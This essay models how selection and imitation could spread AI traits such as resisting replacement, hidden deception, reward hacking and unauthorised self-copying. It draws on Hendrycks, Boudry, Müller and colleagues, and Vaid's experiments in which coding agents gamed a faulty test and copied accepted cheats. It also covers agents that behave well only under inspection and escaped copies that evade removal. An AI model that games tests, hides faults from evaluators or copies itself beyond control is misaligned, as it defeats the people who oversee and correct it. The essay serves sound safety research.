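A small advantage can be enough to transform a population. Suppose 1% of agents resist replacement, and each of them leaves 5% more copies per generation than an ordinary agent does. There is 1 resistant agent for every 99 ordinary ones, and each generation multiplies that ratio by 1.05. After n generations the ratio is

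1.05<sup>n</sup> / 99.

It reaches 1, meaning that half of all agents are resistant, after about 94 generations, or about 25 if the advantage is 20%.

| Generation | Share with a 5% advantage | Share with a 20% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 25 | 3% | 49% |
| 50 | 10% | 99% |
| 94 | 50% | Over 99.9% |

The trait spreads slowly at first, so developers could easily overlook it. Its 94 generations take 31 years if a generation is a new model every four months, but only about three months if it is a set of instructions that users copy and edit every day.

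Developers can stop the spread by removing some of the resistant agents. If they remove a fraction r in each generation, the ratio grows by a factor of 1.05 × (1 − r), which is below 1 when r is more than about 4.8%. Cancelling a 20% advantage requires removing about 17% per generation. Even fairly weak selection by people can therefore stop a harmful trait from spreading, as long as they can recognise it.

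The advantage may also shrink as the trait spreads. An agent that gets its way by intimidating others does well when most of them yield, but less well when most of them fight back. If the advantage is 5% when the trait is very rare and falls by one percentage point for each additional 10% of agents that have the trait, it disappears once half the agents have it, and the trait stops spreading.

Selection can also favour cooperation. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) describes self-replicating programs that developed non-destructive strategies and kept them, including when they had to solve tasks together to get energy. But cooperation among programs would not necessarily extend to people.

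### Hendrycks's countermeasures

Hendrycks suggests giving agents better motivations, limiting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation. None of these is enough alone. An agent may behave well only while people are watching, so rewarding good behaviour can't remove every deceptive agent. Even an agent trained to be honest can mislead people without lying if it sincerely overrates its own usefulness.

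Good agents can also produce bad results together. The slides illustrate this with a model of segregation in which residents move unless more than a third of their neighbours belong to their own group. This mild preference can leave the groups almost completely separated, a problem that testing each resident alone would not reveal.

Regulation could reduce the competition that drives selection. Hendrycks also proposes an AI "Leviathan", a group of AI agents that stops others from behaving selfishly. In realist terms, this would end anarchy among AI systems by giving them an authority. But people would have to prevent its members from colluding and choose them in a way that didn't favour the most power-hungry.

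### Breeding and blind selection

Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, yet most are friendly to people. Boudry and Friederich use this example in *The Selfish Machine?* to argue that selection doesn't necessarily produce selfishness. Breeders let gentle dogs have puppies and often killed aggressive ones, so gentleness spread. Boudry and Friederich think the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates.

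The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has proposed treating natural selection as a matter of degree, with some processes more Darwinian than others. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development differs from typical biological evolution in several ways:

| | Typical evolution in nature | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random changes | Largely deliberate changes by engineers |
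| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, including new designs |
| Inheritance | Mostly from parents | From many systems, including competitors' |
| Who selects | Nobody | Developers, customers and regulators |

They consider the last difference the most important. They say Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that AI will evolve, but then draws conclusions that apply only to blind selection, in which nobody chooses.

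This is a good objection to the comparison with lions. It is weaker against the argument about competition, because a company might deliberately choose an agent that breaks the law when doing so is profitable. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can also make products safer. Air travel became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, and the security failures revealed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, partly because of strict regulation.

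They acknowledge that AI has far more uses than an aircraft and that its designers understand it less well. An AI system might also recognise an inspection and behave better during it, which an aircraft can't do.

*The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) points out that even cattle, bred for thousands of years, still struggle when frightened, because breeding never fully removed their wild ancestors' instincts. AI has no wild ancestors, so it could in principle become more docile than any dog. But language models learn from text by people who want to survive, so developers may have some unwanted habits to remove.

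### Loyal to the owner and hostile to rivals

People have bred some dogs to be aggressive towards strangers but not towards their owners. Boudry and Friederich expect that a military could likewise select the most lethal AI systems while keeping full control over which ones it copied, so these systems would be domesticated but not safe.

Owners could therefore select for AI systems that behave like rival states towards one another. Suppose resisting the owner and sabotaging competitors each give an agent a 5% advantage over ordinary agents in each generation. If the owner removes 10% of the resisters each generation, their numbers fall by 5.5% relative to ordinary agents. If the owner ignores sabotage, the saboteurs' numbers grow by 5% on the same measure. The result would be agents that obey their owner and sabotage competitors to protect or improve its position.

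Boudry argues that even hostile governments wouldn't want AI systems that pursued their own desires and might turn on their makers. That is a reason to expect obedient systems, but they might still show no restraint towards other countries' systems.

The two kinds of behaviour may also be hard to separate. An agent that is good at deceiving competitors might become good at deceiving its owner. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* that selection can change a trait that nobody rewards.

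### Cowen's request for a model

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asks why Hendrycks draws such extreme conclusions without a formal model, when biology and economics have many such models. Cowen thinks a model should include the fact that people, at least at first, will copy the AI systems that please them, and few people look for ruthless assistants. People can also reward an AI system according to its results, as they do with employees, and stop investing in one that won't work.

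*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a case in which people keep much of this control. AI systems design their successors, but people decide how much computing power each system's descendants receive, and that amount is defined as the system's fitness.

In the standard biological model without mutation, average fitness never falls. It rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. Suppose half the population has a fitness of 1 and half has a fitness of 2. The average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the average rises by 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17.

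This rule no longer holds once AI systems can redesign their successors completely. A system might design a worse successor, which designs a worse one still. Long-run success therefore depends on how well a whole line of descendants does. For example, suppose system A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while system B and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. A's line triples in one generation and then stops growing. After three generations, B's line is 1.5<sup>3</sup>, or about 3.4, times its original size, and it keeps growing.

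Harris proves that fitness does approach the highest level the systems can reach if two further conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every system must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which can only copy itself. Locked copies preserve good designs even when other successors are worse.

Cowen may be right that AI systems will evolve to please people, but this helps people only if they reward the right things. Suppose a system can gain up to 10 units of computing power through real ability and up to 3 more by fooling its evaluators. Selection then favors systems that approach the full 13 units, which takes both ability and deception. Evolving to please people could therefore make AI systems more deceptive.

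Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. That would remove the reward for flattering an evaluator, but a system that could tamper with the test would still gain by doing so. Even when nearly all systems have high fitness, a few bad ones could cause a catastrophe.

The model also doesn't let AI systems communicate or adjust their designs in response to rivals, so it can't explain alliances or balancing. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) examines the related question of how the speed of evolution changes when AI systems pass on improvements they have acquired. It mentions a companion paper by Lo and Zhao on when selection produces AI behaviour that benefits people.

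### When breeders select for apparent docility

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the comparison with domestication is too reassuring. They distinguish "breeder" settings, in which people choose which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" settings, in which nobody chooses, and either can go wrong.

Breeders can select only for what they observe. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that tests of increasingly complex AI systems will inevitably examine their behaviour and could miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously once in 10,000 tasks, there is about a 90% chance that none of 1,000 tests will reveal the failure. A million uses of that system would produce about 100 such failures.

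Selection could also favour agents that hide their faults. Boudry and Friederich object that an AI system which conceals its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where selfishness comes from. But deception doesn't have to begin with a selfish plan, as a cuckoo's egg fools other birds without intending anything. In a later essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts that blind evolution can produce this kind of deception, but says AI companies currently respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models.

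Retraining works against the deception that companies notice. Suppose 10% of agents are openly selfish, 0.1% are selfish in ways that tests rarely detect, and both kinds have a 5% advantage. Developers remove 20% of the open kind in each generation but only 2% of the hidden kind. Relative to ordinary agents, the open kind shrinks by 16% per generation and the hidden kind grows by 2.9%. After 20 generations, selfish agents have fallen from 10.1% of the population to about 0.5%, so the tests appear to be working. But after about 238 generations, the hidden kind makes up half the population.

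### Many breeders and cleverer animals

Control is also weaker when anyone can copy and modify a model. Müller and colleagues argue that even if a developer selects for docility, some later users will select for addictiveness, offensive ability or skill at avoiding filters. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, since medieval farmers had no central plan either, and that having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish in the same way. This is a good reply to the claim that selection has become blind, but an agent that a criminal bred deliberately can still be dangerous.

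Another difference is that farmers bred cattle for milk, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could make the systems harder to control. Boudry points out that chess programs became far better at chess than any person without becoming harder to control. But chess programs are a weak test because, as he and Friederich acknowledge, they lack information about what they are and how people trained them. They report that many people expect developers to build systems that have this information, since such systems would be more powerful.

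### Agents that copy themselves

If AI systems begin to reproduce without human supervision, the domestication argument no longer applies. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", and agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems competing in this way could be a grave danger. They can't rule out that systems will escape by accident or that someone will set up such a contest deliberately. After the exchange with Hendrycks, Boudry took evolutionary scenarios more seriously, while Friederich became less worried about evolution but still worried about other dangers from AI.

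Boudry now thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral. They would be hard to eliminate, because every failed attempt would spare the ones that were best at escaping, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria behind. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with no permanent winner. He thinks escaped AI systems would threaten humanity's existence only if they could improve themselves extremely fast.

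Müller and colleagues are less willing to wait. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, and in which they exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. These abilities could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin, even though evolution didn't produce them. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a measurable way to tell when a group of agents becomes able to evolve, because the line between breeding and an ecosystem is otherwise hard to enforce.

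Watching each escaped agent may not be enough. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, proves that the number of unauthorised copies can grow without limit even if each leaves fewer than one successor on average. To use invented numbers, suppose 1% of a company's authorised copies produce an escaped copy in each generation, and each escaped copy leaves half a successor on average before somebody removes it. If the company keeps 1,000 authorised copies, the number of escaped ones levels off at 20. If the authorised population starts at 1,000 and doubles every generation, there are about 6,800 escaped copies after ten generations, and their number keeps doubling too.

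A population of agents can also become more dangerous without any kind of agent in it changing its behaviour. Suppose one variant makes an unauthorised copy 0.5% of the time, another does so 3% of the time, and a regulator allows an average of 1%. If the riskier variant makes up 1% of the population, the average is about 0.53%, which is within the limit. If that variant then spreads with a 5% advantage per generation, it reaches a fifth of the population after about 66 generations, and the average passes 1%. Testing the original agents again would not reveal the problem, because none of them has changed.

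## How to tell selection from strategy

Suppose a company finds that its AI agent has been collecting passwords it doesn't need. The agent may have worked out that the passwords would help it against a rival's agent. Or it may have no such plan and collect them only because agents that do so have lasted longer and been imitated more often. Realists disagree in much the same way about why states seek power.

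### Waltz's firms and Mearsheimer's planners

Mearsheimer (2009) points out in *Reckless States and Realism* that Waltz never assumed that states are rational. Waltz thought that leaders often ignore the balance of power, usually because of domestic politics, and that their states then suffer for it. States that follow successful practices tend to rise, and the others "fall by the wayside". Mearsheimer instead assumes that great powers usually look ahead, consider how others will respond, and compare each option's drawbacks and chances of success. They still make mistakes, because rivals hide things from them. A critic on the website E-IR thinks that the two men disagree partly because they mean different things by rationality.

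Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, traces Waltz's argument to economists of around 1950. When research showed that managers rarely make the calculations economic theory attributed to them, these economists replied that firms that happened to do the profitable thing would survive anyway. One of them, Stephen Enke, compared such firms to flies inside a warm house on a cold night, which are no cleverer than the flies dying outside.

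In Waltz's theory, competition eliminates unsuccessful states, and the rest imitate successful ones. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, states also copy their rivals' military practices even when those practices conflict with their own ideology.

Selection by elimination is weak among states because so few of them disappear. But remaining a great power is much harder than surviving, and Rendall argues that selection works mainly by determining which states keep that status. Sweden stopped competing after the 17th century and had three fairly quiet centuries. Prussia kept expanding, came to dominate Germany, and set it on a path that ended in partition. Sweden is the better model for a state that wants safety, but states like Prussia have more effect on world politics. Great powers therefore tend to behave as if they wanted influence, whatever their leaders want.

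Companies retire AI models far more often than wars destroy states, so selection should be stronger among AI systems than among states. The most influential agents would be the ones that people use and copy most, which may not be the ones best at protecting themselves.

### What each account predicts

Selection can make agents look as if they had planned, so watching them in stable conditions reveals little about whether they did. Selection and strategy predict different behavior when conditions change.

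| Question | If agents calculate | If selection or imitation is at work |
|---|---|---|
| How does a new AI system with no history of competition behave? | It competes as soon as it understands that it has dangerous rivals | It competes only if it inherited the habit or has seen others compete |
| How fast does behaviour change when incentives change? | At once, in the same system | Over generations, or as fast as agents copy one another |
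| Does making intentions visible reduce conflict? | Yes, if the systems mainly fear each other | Not much, unless it changes which agents people keep and copy |
| Does removing one aggressive system help? | Yes, if the others know it has gone and don't expect another | Only for a while, if the conditions that favoured it remain |
| Does power-seeking need foresight? | Yes | No |

In the *Hobbesian Trap* example, 10% of players would attack anyone, and fear of them led all the others to attack too. If those players were removed and everyone knew it, the rest could safely hold back. Removal is less effective when aggression spreads by selection. If people remove nine tenths of an aggressive variant that has a 5% advantage per generation, its ratio to ordinary agents returns to its earlier level in about 47 generations.

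The traits that selection favors also depend on who does the selecting. Nationalism made armies stronger in the early 19th century, but Rendall notes that European monarchs feared it and sidelined its supporters. An AI agent that wins contracts but alarms its own managers could likewise fail to spread.

Selection and strategy can also reinforce each other. Mearsheimer argues that if reckless states are as common as Waltz believed, sensible states have to be more aggressive than Waltz advised. Reckless opponents are harder to deter, and allies may be too foolish to help in time. He thinks even a preventive war against Germany in 1936 would have been better than letting Hitler grow stronger. Selection might similarly produce a few reckless AI systems, and the others might then calculate that they should strike first.

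### Agents that copy a cheat

The best evidence on imitation comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with coding agents, covering 20,111 submissions. Vaid fixed the designs and predictions in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. They were instructed not to get around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could still cheat, for example by writing a program that returned the wrong answer the faulty test required.

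In one experiment, agents in teams of 4 or 16 shared a file that listed their teammates' previous submissions and marked those that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw a cheating submission marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat. The file contained the work of live teammates, so a problem that led one agent to cheat would probably lead the others to cheat too. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled what was in the file. One accepted cheat in the file raised the cheating rate of GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in the team experiment, from 44% to 96%. GPT-4.1's rate rose even more, from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's went from 17% to 58%.

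The agents could have been calculating, imitating or both. Four conditions from separate experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna help distinguish these explanations. They differ in whether the agent could see a teammate's cheat, and in whether its instructions included a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated in each condition.

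| | No cheat in view | Teammate's cheat in view |
|---|---|---|
| Without the sentence about acceptance | 6 | 64 |
| With the sentence about acceptance | 44 | 96 |

The agents that saw no cheating had nobody to copy. One sentence about how the system would judge their work still raised their cheating rate from 6% to 44%, with no change to the model. We would expect such an immediate response if the agents were calculating, although they may have taken the sentence as permission to cheat.

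Without that sentence, seeing a teammate cheat raised the rate from 6% to 64%, as expected if agents imitate each other. But the cheat also showed agents how to pass a test that no honest program could pass, so some may have been learning a method more than following the group. In the bottom right condition, the file also marked the cheat as accepted.

Both processes seem to have occurred in the teams. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty, and their cheating then gave others examples to copy.

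Waltz expected states to copy what succeeds, and the agents did copy accepted cheats most often, but many also copied cheats that had failed. When agents could read in the file that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% still cheated, compared with 96% without that line. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw one of these cheats also cheated. An agent whose only goal was to get its work accepted would have had little reason to copy a rejected cheat.

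### How far the habit spread

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest work of six neighbours. The file did not mark any work as accepted or rejected. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Where the planted honest agents gave no warnings, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Among those other agents, the ratio of cheaters to non-cheaters grew by about half each round. With the 5% advantage in the earlier selection example, the same increase would take about 25 generations. Imitation can therefore change a population quickly even when no agent disappears.

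However, the planted cheater had only six neighbours among 191 live agents, so most of the first 11% can't have copied it. Some may have cheated because honest work kept failing. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did when the file was empty. The spread also depended on the task, as none of the 3,055 submissions on a second problem broke the rule.

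Selection needs traits that last, as Rendall points out, and this habit of cheating lasted only under some conditions. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were then given a new problem with an empty file. If they stayed in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had also been empty. If a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so ending the conversation removed most of the habit.

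Most of these results come from GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Cheating on a test also differs from seeking power. But if agents can pick up a forbidden shortcut from one another this quickly, they might pick up a habit of collecting passwords the same way.

### Tournaments in which strategies reproduce

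Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, had language models calculate their moves and then applied selection to the results. The models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against ten simple programs. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0. The models were given these payoffs and the chance that the match would end after each round.

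A tournament began with two copies of each of the 12 players and had five phases. In each phase, every copy played every other. The number of copies in the next phase was roughly

N × (F / M)<sup>2</sup>,

where N is a player's current number of copies, F is its average score per move, and M is the average of F across the different players. Four copies that scored 20% above average would become six after rounding, while four that scored 20% below average would become three. Payne and Alloui-Cros then adjusted the total back to 24.

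The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, both now old models.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated | Copies in the last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | Gemini 2, GPT-4o mini 3, a program that guesses its opponent's strategy 7, others 12 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | Two of every player, as at the start |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | Gemini 16, Suspicious Tit for Tat 8, all others extinct |

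The payoffs match those in the earlier example of two colluding agents, where cooperation could last only if the weight on the next round was at least 0.5. Here that weight is the chance that the match continues, which is 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25 in the three tournaments. So cooperation can last in the first two but not in the third, and Gemini changed its behaviour accordingly. Selection can't explain that change, because every copy of Gemini was the same model. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and was extinct by the third phase.

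Selection then spread Gemini's choice through the population. The only other survivor was Suspicious Tit for Tat, a program that defects first and then copies its opponent's last move. Nearly every move now earned 1 point, although everyone would have earned 3 by cooperating. A strategy can therefore spread because it beats its rivals and still leave the population worse off.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once and squared the scores, which made small differences matter more. Models from rival companies can also cooperate. In another tournament, with a 10% chance of ending after each round, Gemini, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku made up most of the players, and all three cooperated more than 92% of the time. Claude was the most forgiving, cooperating again after 63% of the rounds in which an opponent had exploited it, compared with 9% for Gemini.

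Chupilkin's war games also suggest calculation, because most wars began before the agents had any history to learn from. They also provide some evidence about visible intentions. When agents could exchange messages, the number of games in which both attacked fell from 27 to 7 out of 80, while the number in which only one attacked barely changed, from 25 to 27. One would expect this if communication reduces fear more than it reduces the temptation to exploit a peaceful rival. But most of the change came from the prospect of talking, not from the messages themselves.

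### Models that have read the textbooks

A model that attacks a rival in its first game may be repeating a pattern from its training text, which probably includes Thucydides, histories of the Cold War and many explanations of the prisoner's dilemma. It would then compete at once, as the strategy explanation predicts, without having worked out a strategy.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memory was of limited use in their tournaments, because the models faced random endings and unfamiliar opponents. One of Gemini's mistakes supports this. When each round had a 75% chance of ending the match, Gemini calculated that a match would last four rounds on average. The correct figure is 1.33, and four would be right for a 25% chance. Gemini then cooperated, which it almost never did in that tournament, so the calculation apparently affected its choice.

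But in the same explanation, Gemini praised Tit for Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent, as "nice", "retaliatory" and "forgiving". These are standard terms from the literature on such tournaments. Gemini seems to have remembered a famous strategy and used faulty arithmetic to decide whether it applied. People also learn strategy from books, so a model that remembers an idea may still be thinking.

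A better test would use a situation in which the familiar lesson is wrong. Researchers could describe two hostile powers in an arms race but set the payoffs so that each does better by disarming, whatever the other does. A model that arms anyway is probably following the story. They could then present the same payoffs as a choice between two unnamed buttons. If the model now chooses correctly, its earlier mistake came from the story rather than from trouble with the arithmetic. There is some reason to expect such an effect, since in Masumori and Ikegami's experiment with starving agents, one sentence telling GPT-4o that it was playing a game greatly reduced its attacks.

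### Selection before and after release

Selection and strategy can both shape the same system's behavior at different stages. Training is a kind of selection. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, and the training process strengthens whatever produced the ones that scored well. A model may therefore be good at calculating because calculation earned high scores. If it then faces a rival, it can work out a new plan that training did not select. If the plan succeeds, the model's owner may keep it in use, and other agents may copy the plan.

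The remedy depends on the stage at which the behaviour arises. If an agent is calculating, better defences or a way to verify promises should change its behaviour. If training rewarded the behaviour, developers need to change what training rewards. If agents are imitating one another, overseers have to act early. In Vaid's experiments, 20% of agents cheated after an honest teammate warned them about an unmarked cheat, but 82% did after the same warning about an accepted one. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the work is accepted.

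The company whose agent collects passwords could start by running a fresh copy that has no memory and can't see other agents' work. If the copy doesn't collect passwords, the original probably picked up the habit from its memory or from other agents. If the copy does, the company can make the passwords useless and tell the copy that they no longer work. A copy that stops at once was probably collecting them for a purpose, and one that continues probably has a habit from training. A copy that recognised the test could mislead the company by stopping, so the result would be more reliable if the test looked like ordinary work.
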